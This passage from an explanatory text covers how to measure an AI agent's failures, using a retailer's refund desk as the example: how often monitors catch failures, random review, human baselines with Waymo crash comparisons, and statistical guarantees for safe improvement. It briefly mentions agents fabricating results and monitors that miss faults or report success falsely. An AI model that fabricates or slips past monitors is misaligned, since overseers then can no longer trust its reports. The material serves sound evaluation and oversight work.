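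The observer caught none of these failures in ordinary operation, although one of its reports helped lead the user to the disabled jobs. People found most of them by auditing the code or reading the observer's reports skeptically. The operators found two by checking the switch and the shadow data before going live. Wu's first draft listed only eight failures, and a comparison with the project's change log turned up two more. The same two operators built, ran and judged the observer, so the fixed rules were a necessary protection but don't replace an outside evaluation.

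### Detection rates from planted faults

To learn how often a monitor catches failures, the retailer has to plant many faults and count how many it catches. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted underpayments, its measured detection rate is 90%. With only 50 trials, chance can shift this figure, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%.

The exact method for such intervals, named after Clopper and Pearson, excludes a true rate if it would produce a result at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time. The calculation is easy for Wu's four new patterns. If the observer really caught 60% of such cases, it would miss four in a row with probability

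0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 2.6%,

which is just above the limit. Zero catches out of four is therefore still compatible with a true rate near 60%.

| Caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 60% |

The interval accounts only for chance. Fifty underpayments on nearly identical orders amount to one test repeated 50 times. Wu also based the observer's signals on the same incidents that supplied the six known patterns, so a perfect score on those patterns was almost certain.

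A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had language models review computer chip designs. GPT-4.1 missed only 2% of the faulty designs but rejected 59% of the correct ones. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) made 637 pairs of agent runs to count both kinds of error. Each pair has one run with a planted fault and one clean run of the same task. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Their LLM-based verifier, which checks each claim against its source before relying on it, caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs, for a score of 95 points.

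### Failures nobody imagined

Planted faults are limited to those someone has thought of, and that person has often written the monitor too, so a perfect score can mean little. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector caught all 50 planted failures in which an agent skipped a step. The researchers had created these failures by withholding the tools whose use the detector checks, and they acknowledge that this guaranteed the result.

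Several studies have measured how much detection falls when the faults come from a different source. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs what a tool's results should look like, for example that prices are always positive. It caught about 80% of a benchmark's planted faults, but only 46% of a new set written by an author who had seen Wu's classes of incidents and not the monitor's rules. In the new set, it still caught 83% of the faults in structured values such as prices, but only 22% of those inside plausible text.

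Mahmud compared real and planted bugs in the same 42 chip designs. The 12 models acting as reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Dubey's anomaly detector caught many injected failures, but when Dubey tried such monitors on 11 failures that arose naturally, they caught one of three fabrications and ranked the failed runs no better than chance. Dubey had set the agent to behave more randomly in these runs than in the calibration runs, which may explain part of the drop.

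Planted faults can be harder to diagnose than natural ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), the best of three models located the cause of 43% of planted faults in data systems and 70% of natural ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, although the sets shared no kinds of fault. The evidence is weak because there were only ten natural incidents, but it suggests that planted faults are more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting how many real failures each will catch.

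The retailer can weaken the objection by having someone who has never seen the monitor's rules write the faults. Apart from the planted fault, each altered run must also look like an ordinary one. *CatchBench* (2026), which plants faults in real agent runs, checks whether a simple detector could recognize the altered runs from side effects of the editing. It also has people confirm that the planted step is a real fault. But even a well-made set contains only faults that somebody thought of.

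### Random review

Experts who review randomly chosen runs don't need to know in advance which failures to look for. They work out what should have happened in each run and compare it with what actually happened. A new kind of failure is as likely to enter the sample as an equally common familiar one.

Random selection from all runs wastes reviewers' time, however, because most runs are healthy. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring a detection rate usefully requires about 100 confirmed failures. Reviewers have to read about 1,000 runs to find that many if 10% of runs fail, and about 10,000, a week's output for the refund desk, if the rate is 1%.

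It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged runs separately and then weight the results by the size of each group. Let *F* be the number of real failures among the flagged runs and *N* the number of unflagged runs. If reviewers read *n* of the unflagged runs and find *m* failures, the estimated detection rate is

*F* / (*F* + *N* × *m*/*n*).

Suppose the refund desk's monitor flags 492 of the week's 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm 300 of them as failures. The reviewers then read 600 of the 9,508 unflagged runs and find 6 more failures. At that rate, the monitor missed about 95 failures in total, so it caught 300 of about 395, or 76%. The 95% interval is wide, about 59% to 90%, because the estimate of missed failures rests on only six cases. At five minutes per run, reviewing all 1,092 runs takes 91 hours.

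*TensorBound* (2026), a study of software bug reports, used the same method to test its first filter. Two reviewers found 4 relevant reports in a sample of 600 that the filter had excluded, which implied that it had missed about 45 in total. The filter had kept 264 relevant reports, or about 85% of the estimated total, with an interval from 70% to 95%.

Reviewers can narrow the interval by sampling more heavily from unflagged runs that look risky for some other reason, such as orders with several returned items, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that the ideal selection would consist entirely of failures. Reviewers don't know in advance which runs failed, so some of the sample should still come from runs that look ordinary. The retailer should also repeat the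 review when the model behind an LLM judge changes.

### Rare and unrecognized failures

Random review answers the objection for common failures but does little for rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing a kind of failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 runs, or three weeks of the desk's output. If they read 600 unflagged runs and find no failures, the true rate among such runs could still be about 0.5%, or nearly 50 missed failures a week.

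Dubey ran into this limit in a study of fabrication with rules fixed in advance. The plan required at least 10 fabrications, but only 2 candidates turned up in 55 runs, so Dubey made no claim about detection. Missing one $72 underpayment a week would do the retailer little damage, but one wrong $50,000 payment a year could do much more. For rare, expensive failures, the retailer has to rely mostly on planted faults, and there the objection still applies almost in full.

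Reviewers can also look at a failure and not recognize it. Mohl and colleagues tested automated scanners that look for flaws in benchmarks, using human judgment as the standard. Their reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a flaw, and the scanners found some flaws that people would have struggled to find without help. In the final test, the reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Measured this way, detection rates ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the scanner and the flaw.

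If reviewers overlook the same share of failures in flagged and unflagged runs, the estimated detection rate stays about right. More likely, a smooth, false message fools both the monitor and the reviewer, so reviewers overlook more failures in the unflagged runs and the estimate is too high. If reviewers at the refund desk recognize only half of the failures among the unflagged runs, they found 6 but there were really 12 in the sample. The monitor then missed about 190 failures in the week, and its detection rate is 61% instead of 76%. The retailer can measure the reviewers' own detection rate by slipping known failures into their sample, but somebody has to imagine those failures too. Giving reviewers records from outside the run, such as the warehouse's list of returned items, helps more.

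If a request never reaches the agent, there is no run to review, so the retailer should draw its sample from incoming requests. Wu's operators found other hidden failures by reading each check's code and asking what it would report if the thing it checked had already failed. A program that verified an audit log returned "ok" after somebody deleted the whole log. A scan for leaked passwords reported "no leaks" when it had been unable to run.

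## Choosing and measuring a baseline

With a tested monitor and regular reviews, the retailer can estimate how many refunds its agent gets wrong. Whether 300 mistakes a week is a good result depends on what would happen to the same requests without the agent. The baseline so far has been the human team's 4% error rate, but a comparison needs more than a percentage.

### What a baseline has to specify

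A baseline has five parts: a named alternative, a task population, an outcome measure, a period, and a method of finding failures.

| Part | At the refund desk | A mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named alternative | The present team, including its supervisors, working without the agent | Comparing the agent with new hires only |
| Task population | Every refund request that reaches the desk | Leaving out requests that staff pass on to a specialist |
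| Outcome measure | A refund is wrong if the amount differs from the amount due, a required approval is missing, or the reply misstates what happened | Counting only wrong amounts |
| Period | September to November | Comparing a quiet month with the holiday season |
| Method of finding failures | Reviewers compare a random sample of 1,500 refunds with the order, warehouse and approval records | Counting only the mistakes that customers complain about |

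Suppose the reviewers find 60 wrong refunds among the 1,500. The measured rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 3.1% to 5.1%, so the team makes between 310 and 510 mistakes a week. The retailer cannot yet tell whether an agent that makes 380 mistakes a week is better than the team.

### Five possible alternatives

In an invented example, a retailer's agent makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 requests. The retailer could compare the agent with people, existing software, an earlier version of the agent, people using the agent, or doing nothing.

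| Alternative | Its mistakes | Is the agent better? |
|---|---|---|
| Human team alone | 400 | Yes |
| Fixed-rule software, which can process only the 6,000 simplest requests | 60, against the agent's 90 on those requests | No |
| Previous version of the agent | 250 | No |
| Agent proposes, an employee approves | 200 | No |
| Nobody answers the requests | 8,500, one for each customer who is due a refund | Yes |

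The agent is better than the human team here, but the retailer has three better options than giving it every request. One is to have the software handle the simple requests and the agent handle the rest, which reduces the total to 60 + 210 = 270 mistakes. The right comparison depends on the decision. To decide whether to install an update, the retailer needs to compare it with the previous version, though a series of such comparisons can hide a slow decline over many releases.

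Evaluators often don't test how well a human and an agent work together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech et al., 2026) criticizes the field for concentrating on what AI systems achieve autonomously. Some evaluators do test the combination, in what NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, calls "human uplift studies". These measure how much better people perform with an AI system than with the "status quo". At the refund desk, the combination makes the fewest mistakes but takes up employees' time, so the retailer has to weigh 100 fewer mistakes a week against their wages.

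An agent easily beats a baseline of doing nothing when customers are waiting for their money, but it may not when the task is new. Suppose an agent searches old orders for refunds that customers never claimed, and pays 500 correctly and 50 wrongly. Counting only mistakes would favor doing nothing, because there would have been no wrong payments without the agent. The outcome measure also has to include the 500 customers who gained.

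### What companies compare their agents with

Many teams don't compare their agents with anything. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025, 14 with an agent in full production and 6 with a pilot. They also ran a 47-question survey, which received 306 valid responses, and kept the 86 that described a system in production or pilot use.

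Only 39% of the surveyed teams compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or people doing the work. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set, meaning a collection of tasks with known correct outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent. One of the other five teams built its set from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as support tickets.

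In the survey, where teams could name several methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, 52% used an LLM judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people review some of its verdicts.

The interviews give several reasons for the missing baselines:

- The old process may mix people, procedures and software. One team's agent replaced a personnel workflow in which employees and programs had shared the work, so there was no single performance figure to compare with.
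- The outcome may arrive late. An agent that handles insurance approvals gets its feedback through financial losses or delays for patients.
- Correct answers may be expensive. In regulated fields without public data, teams spent months collecting and labeling examples.
- Each client may need a different agent. One supplier of voice agents adapts the tools and the dialogue for every customer, so a shared benchmark would not fit.

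The refund desk's baseline is easier to measure because its old process has a definite output, the amount paid, and most of the records needed to check that amount are available within days.

The study also shows that speed is easy to compare. Teams commonly measured how long a task took from start to finish, and some reported that agents that take minutes were ten times faster than people. These measurements don't show whether the work was correct. Among respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, but the survey covered only agents in use, and a team that found its agent worse would probably have dropped it.

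These percentages are rough. Pan and colleagues first sought interviews with teams in their own professional network, then looked more widely, and most of the teams they interviewed work in the Americas. They distributed the survey through a conference, a meetup, an online course and social media, and every question was optional. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, so the 74% has an interval of about 55% to 88% from sampling error alone. Pan and colleagues present the patterns as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

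### Unfair comparisons

Even a well-defined baseline is misleading if the agent's tasks differ from those used to measure the baseline. Companies tend to give a new agent the easy tasks first, which is prudent but makes its performance look better than it would on the full mix. For example, a retailer might send the agent 90% simple refund requests when only 60% of all its refund requests are simple.

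| | Wrong on simple requests | Wrong on complex requests | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team, full mix | 2% | 7% | 4.0% |
| Agent, easier mix | 3% | 9% | 3.6% |

The agent is worse at both kinds of request and still has the better overall score. To correct this, the retailer can calculate how the team would have done on the agent's mix. If *w_k* is the share of requests of type *k* in that mix, and *r_k* is the team's failure rate on that type, the adjusted rate is

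Σ *w_k r_k* = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 7% = 2.5%,

which the retailer can fairly compare with the agent's 3.6%.

The correction works only if the types capture what makes a request difficult. An employee who decides which requests look safe for the agent may notice warning signs that no field records. Assigning requests at random avoids this problem. The retailer can also run the agent in shadow mode on the team's requests, so that both process the same ones, but a shadow agent cannot ask the customer questions.

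Human corrections can also make an agent look more accurate than it is. If the agent proposes a wrong refund in 6% of cases and employees fix two-thirds of those before payment, 2% of cases end in a wrong refund. That 2% is the error rate of the agent and the employees together. If a retailer mistakes it for the agent's own error rate and dismisses the employees, the rate will triple to 6%. The risk is widespread, since 68% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

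An average can also hide a rare but severe failure. Suppose the team makes 400 mistakes a week at $20 each, for a total of $8,000. The agent makes only 300 mistakes a week at $20 each, but about once every four weeks it also makes one that costs $50,000. Its mistakes cost $6,000 + $12,500 = $18,500 in an average week, more than twice as much as the team's. A two-week trial would miss the $50,000 mistake about 60% of the time. The retailer therefore needs to measure severe failures separately, which takes much more data.

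The retailer may also look harder for failures on one side than the other. If it checks every agent trace but learns of the team's mistakes only from complaints, the agent will look worse than it is. Researchers comparing driverless cars with human drivers have faced this problem on a large scale.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo runs a taxi service without human drivers in several US cities. Since 2021, a federal order has required it and its competitors to report their crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cautions that these crash counts do not measure risk, because a fleet that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage, but most competitors release few such figures or none.

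The most recent peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is by its own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, takes a different approach. Waymo has since extended its own comparison to June 2026.

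| Comparison | Miles | Outcome | Waymo against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Intersection crashes with an injury | 96% fewer | 87% to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Intersection crashes with an airbag deployment | 91% fewer | 76% to 98% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes that people would report to police | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% |
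| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the last two rows are calculated from Waymo's counts and treat the human rates as exact. Waymo counted about 183 and 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024 and 58, respectively. The comparisons are not independent, because their miles overlap and both the mileage data and the crash reports come from Waymo, but they show whether the result holds when the method changes.

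**Unreported crashes.** The federal order required Waymo to report almost any physical contact, while people often drive away from minor collisions without reporting them. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Without adjusting for the difference in reporting, Waymo's crash rate looks over 80% higher.

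There are two ways to correct this. Waymo raises the human figure by dividing the number of reported injury crashes by 0.68, because US regulators estimate that 32% of them never reach the police. Teoh and colleagues instead lower the Waymo figure by counting only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They read every crash report and found that only 64 of the 372 crashes qualified, even with the doubtful ones included, which gives 1.28 per million miles.

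Either correction could be wrong, but neither could easily account for the whole difference. Without Waymo's adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Teoh and colleagues' result would disappear only if about 203 of the 372 crashes qualified, which would mean the researchers had misjudged about 139 of them. They also checked their judgments against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 16% of the crashes they rejected and 68% of those they were confident qualified.

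Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human baseline because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, 2021 to 2024. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, and it weights human crash rates by where in each city Waymo's cars drive, the same kind of adjustment as the 2.5% at the refund desk. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area, found 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must come from other differences, probably mainly the location of the driving. Waymo still has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers under both methods, by 90% and 76%.

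Neither method can adjust for everything. Waymo cannot correct for the time of day because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers', but nobody knows how many miles either group drove in the dark.

**Different meanings of an outcome.** A driverless car may be empty, with no passenger to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless vehicles from several operators with police-reported crashes of human-driven ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless vehicles with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Correcting for this makes sense when comparing how well the cars drive, but not when comparing how many people are hurt, because empty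 cars do reduce injuries.

Towing is another example. People usually have a car towed because of damage, but Jang notes that fleet operators also collect cars that cannot resume driving by themselves. Jang's full collection has 2,450 crashes, some with a human supervising the automated vehicle. Tow trucks took away only the automated vehicle in 791 of them and the other vehicle in 159, although the automated vehicle was more often the one hit while standing still. At the refund desk, "case reopened" could be just as misleading if the agent's software reopens cases automatically and employees reopen them only after a complaint.

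A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company's records count each of its own vehicles that crashes, while official statistics often count crashes. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo warns that comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate can make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

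**Rare outcomes.** Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. At the human rate in their data, about 0.022 per million miles, human drivers would have an average of 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time. The study could therefore show a clear difference in ordinary crashes but not in fatal ones. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is also uncertain because it was based on two crashes.

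A human baseline depends on which humans it includes. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a car "safe". In other research, Waymo has also used a stricter baseline, an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. The retailer could calculate an equivalent error rate for the best employees on its refund desk. If they get 1.5% of requests wrong, an agent that gets 3% wrong would improve on the team's average but still have twice the error rate of the best employees.

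### Guidance on human baselines

Researchers who test AI models often describe their human baselines poorly. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score, but only one stated how much time the participants had. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a score of 80% came from people who had ten seconds per image or ten minutes.

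Official guidance is at an early stage. In a notice that asked for comments until March 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer more specific advice. They consulted 23 experts and drew up a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. A report that uses a human baseline should cover:

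1. who the people were and how the evaluators recruited them;
2. how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's;
3. how the evaluators got them to perform, which at a refund desk would include the time, tools and incentives they had.

A report that claims a model scores "above human average" should say how expert the humans were. If a report has no human baseline, it should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another comparison. By that standard, the 26% of teams that saw no meaningful baseline would still need to offer a comparison, such as with the agent's previous version.

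McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for one field but expect many of its points to apply in others. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed baseline would comply if the report described it fully. McCaslin and colleagues also ask evaluators to state which results would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. The retailer can do this by fixing all five parts of its baseline before it sees the agent's results. Otherwise it could choose whichever month or group of employees makes the agent look best.

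The RAVE checklist, a more specialized guide for crash researchers studying automated vehicles, recommends crashes per mile over miles per crash, because equal increases in miles per crash represent unequal reductions in crashes. Similarly, for refunds, going from 25 to 50 requests per mistake prevents 200 mistakes in 10,000 requests, while going from 50 to 75 prevents only 67.

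## What a performance guarantee against a baseline requires

Once the retailer has measured its human team's performance, it can require the agent to do at least as well. A performance guarantee makes this requirement precise by stating that the agent's performance will stay above a given level with a given probability, under stated assumptions. The guarantee depends on how well the retailer can detect the agent's failures, because any failure it misses is counted as a success.

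### The general form

Most guarantees of this kind have the form

P(performance of the new system ≥ performance of the baseline − *ε*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies the guarantee to programs that learn from records of past decisions. The guarantee works equally well for the refund desk.

| Part | Meaning | At the refund desk |
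|---|---|---|
| Performance of the new system | Share of all requests, including future ones, that the agent handles correctly | Unknown, so the retailer estimates it from checked runs |
| Performance of the baseline | The same share for the human team | 96% |
| *ε*, the margin | The loss the retailer would accept | 1 percentage point, or 100 extra mistakes a week |
| *δ*, the risk | The chance of approving an agent that falls short | 5% |

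With these values, the agent has to get at least 95% of requests right, which allows 500 mistakes in an average week.

The 95% confidence means that an agent that makes 600 mistakes a week has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that 95% of approved agents are good enough. If the retailer tests 100 agents that are all too weak, about five may pass, and every approved agent would then be too weak.

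Finding no evidence that an agent is worse is much easier than finding evidence that it is not worse by more than *ε*. Suppose the agent fails on 6 of 100 trial requests. The 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 2% to 13%. This includes the team's 4%, so the trial has not shown that the agent is worse. But it also includes 12%, and an agent with that rate would make 1,200 mistakes a week. A smaller trial is more likely to find no difference. A guarantee requires evidence that the agent is not worse by more than *ε*, so the upper limit for its failure rate has to fall below 5%.

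The number of checked runs this takes depends on the margin and the agent's true failure rate. The figures below are the runs needed for an agent with the stated failure rate to have an 80% chance of passing, if the team's 4% is exact and *δ* is 5%.

| Agent's true failure rate | Margin | Checked runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 points | about 770 |
| 4% | 1 point | about 2,700 |
| 4% | 0.5 points | about 10,200 |
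| 3% | 1 point | about 630 |

An agent as good as the team needs more than four times as many checked runs as one that is slightly better. The team's failure rate is also uncertain, since the review of 1,500 human refunds put it between about 3.1% and 5.1%. If the retailer uses 3.1% to be cautious, the agent's limit drops from 5% to 4.1%, and an agent with a 4% failure rate would need about 240,000 checked runs.

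### Undetected failures and the upper bound

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent test runs and nobody finds a failure. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance that all *n* runs succeed is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs, the bound is 1%.

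That calculation assumes that the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only a share *s*, a run produces a detected failure with probability *sr*. The clean result then limits *sr* to about 3/*n*, so the bound on the failure rate itself is

*r* ≈ 3/(*sn*).

| Share of failures detected | Upper bound after 300 clean runs | Mistakes a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 2% | 200 |
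| 20% | 5% | 500 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 10,000 |

Without a known lower limit on *s*, the share of failures the monitor catches, there is no useful upper bound on the failure rate *r*. More runs don't help, because they only narrow the range for the product *sr*. After 30,000 runs with no detected failures, that product is at most about 0.01%. This result fits an agent that fails on one request in 10,000 with a monitor that catches every failure, but it also fits an agent that fails on 10% of requests with a monitor that catches one failure in a thousand.

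The retailer must therefore measure the detection rate, with planted faults or random review, before it can state a bound. In the earlier example, random review gave an estimate of 76%, with an interval from 59% to 90%. Using the low end gives a bound of 3/(0.59 × 300), or 1.7%. The low end of such an interval is above the true detection rate in up to 2.5% of reviews, so the total risk of a wrong bound rises from 5% to at most 7.5%.

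If the detection rate is measured on unrealistic faults, the upper bound on the failure rate will be too low. Panthi and Abdelfattah measured detection rates of 80% and 46% on two sets of planted faults. With those rates, 300 clean runs give bounds of about 1.3% and 2.2%.

### Correcting for misses and false alarms

Most trials produce some alarms, and some of those are false. Let *a* be the share of runs that the monitor flags, *d* its detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. Flagged runs are either detected failures or healthy runs with a false alarm, so

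*a* = *dr* + *f*(1 − *r*), and therefore *r* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. The monitor in the opening example had a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and it flagged 492 of 10,000 runs, or 4.92%. The correction gives (4.92 − 2)/(75 − 2) = 0.04, which matches the true failure rate of 4%.

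Without the correction, even a fairly good judge can overstate or understate a system's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge overrates systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. A refund agent that gets 96% of requests right would score 87.6%.

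The correction becomes unstable when *d* and *f* are close together. Suppose a poor monitor flags 30% of failures and 20% of healthy runs. If the agent fails on 4% of requests, the monitor flags 20.4% of all runs. A retailer that thinks the false-alarm rate is 19% would calculate a failure rate of 12.7%, and one that thinks it is 21% would get −6.7%, which is impossible. For the better monitor, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate gives 5.3% or 2.7% instead of 4%, which is still enough to change whether the agent appears to stay under a 5% limit.

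### How the worse system can look better

The monitor's errors matter most when they differ between the two systems being compared. In the opening example, the retailer saw only half the failures of an agent that got 6% of requests wrong. Suppose it finds 90% of the human team's mistakes, because supervisors know what to look for.

| | Human team | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 4% | 6% |
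| Share of failures found | 90% | 50% |
| Recorded failure rate | 3.6% | 3.0% |

The agent's record still looks better than the team's. With these detection rates, any agent that makes less than 1.8 times as many mistakes as the team will appear to make fewer.

Collecting more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If each side handles 10,000 requests, the 95% interval for the difference in recorded rates is about 0.1 to 1.1 points in the agent's favor, which would be statistically significant on a standard test.

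Dividing each recorded rate by its own detection rate gives the true rates, 4% for the team and 6% for the agent. But if the retailer measures the detection rate only on human refunds and applies that 90% to both, it gets 4.0% for the team and 3.3% for the agent, so the agent still wrongly appears to have the lower rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Two LLM judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mathematics and biology questions with known answers. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by *J* = *d* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. One of the biology comparisons that used a single set of error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which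 model was more accurate.

In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared error rates could be worse than not correcting. This happened when the judge was weak (a *J* of 0.3 on one model) and its *J* on the other model was 0.3 higher. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and the difference between them, with intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing the error rates, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

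A safer method has people label a random sample of each system's own output. One version, called PPI++, starts from the failure rate in the labeled sample and uses the monitor only to adjust it:

estimate = rate in the sample + *λ* × (share flagged in all runs − share flagged in the sample).

Suppose reviewers check 600 random agent runs and find that 6% failed. If the monitor flagged 3.2% of those runs but only 3.0% of all the agent's runs, the sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the method lowers the 6% a little. The size of this adjustment is scaled by a weight *λ*, which depends on how well the monitor's flags match the reviewers' labels. With a nearly useless monitor, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate is almost equal to the failure rate the reviewers found. The method performed well in Fiedler's simulations, but it can't correct for failures that the reviewers miss.

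### Safe improvement over a baseline

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work, have studied how to replace a working method without making things worse. They call a rule for choosing actions a policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum performance and a risk *δ*. Their algorithm proposes a policy that falls below the minimum with probability at most *δ*, or else reports "No Solution Found". It works as follows:

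1. Take records of decisions made by the old policy, and set aside four-fifths of them for the final test.
2. Use the remaining fifth to search for one promising new policy.
3. Use the test records to calculate a lower confidence bound on how the new policy would perform.
4. Return the new policy if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise, return no policy.

The third step estimates the performance of a policy that nobody has used yet by reweighting the old records. Suppose the old policy asks for a photo of the damaged item in 20% of cases and the new one would ask in 80%. Old cases with a photo request then count four times as much, and the others a quarter as much. These weights multiply over successive steps, so five such choices in a row can give a single case a weight of 4^5, or 1,024, and a few records then dominate the result. Laroche and colleagues cite a finding that the amount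 of data this method needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The refund desk can't reweight its records this way, because nobody knows how likely an employee was to choose each action. It has to run the agent on real requests, for example in shadow mode. The rest of the procedure still applies, especially keeping search and test separate. If the retailer tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions on the same test cases, and each version is too weak but has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

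The risk from repeated updates adds up in a similar way. The 2015 paper stated that the risk of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* rounds is at most 2*δ*. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to *kδ*. A retailer that approves a new version every month at a risk of 5% can therefore claim only that the total risk over a year is at most 60%. To keep the yearly total at 5%, it would have to limit the risk of each approval to about 0.4%, which takes more data.

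Thomas and colleagues also distinguish safe algorithms from "semi-safe" ones, which rely on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that averages follow a bell curve. Their safe method made no errors in 100,000 simulated trials, although its permitted error rate was 5%, so it was stricter than necessary and would reject many good policies. The semi-safe methods need less data but can exceed the stated risk.

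Laroche and colleagues avoid some of this caution by changing only part of the policy. Their algorithm counts how often the records contain each action in each situation. The new policy copies the baseline where the count is below a threshold and can depart from it elsewhere to improve performance. The refund desk has 2,000 checked cases for damaged parcels and 12 for customs refunds, so it could let the agent handle damaged parcels and leave customs refunds to the team. In their formula, halving the margin requires four times as many records per action.

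In their experiments, a looser variant of the algorithm was even safer than the original, although it lacks the guarantee. This variant may use a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline does. The original method requires the exact baseline policy, which no one can write down for a human team. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds when the program has to estimate the baseline from recorded actions.

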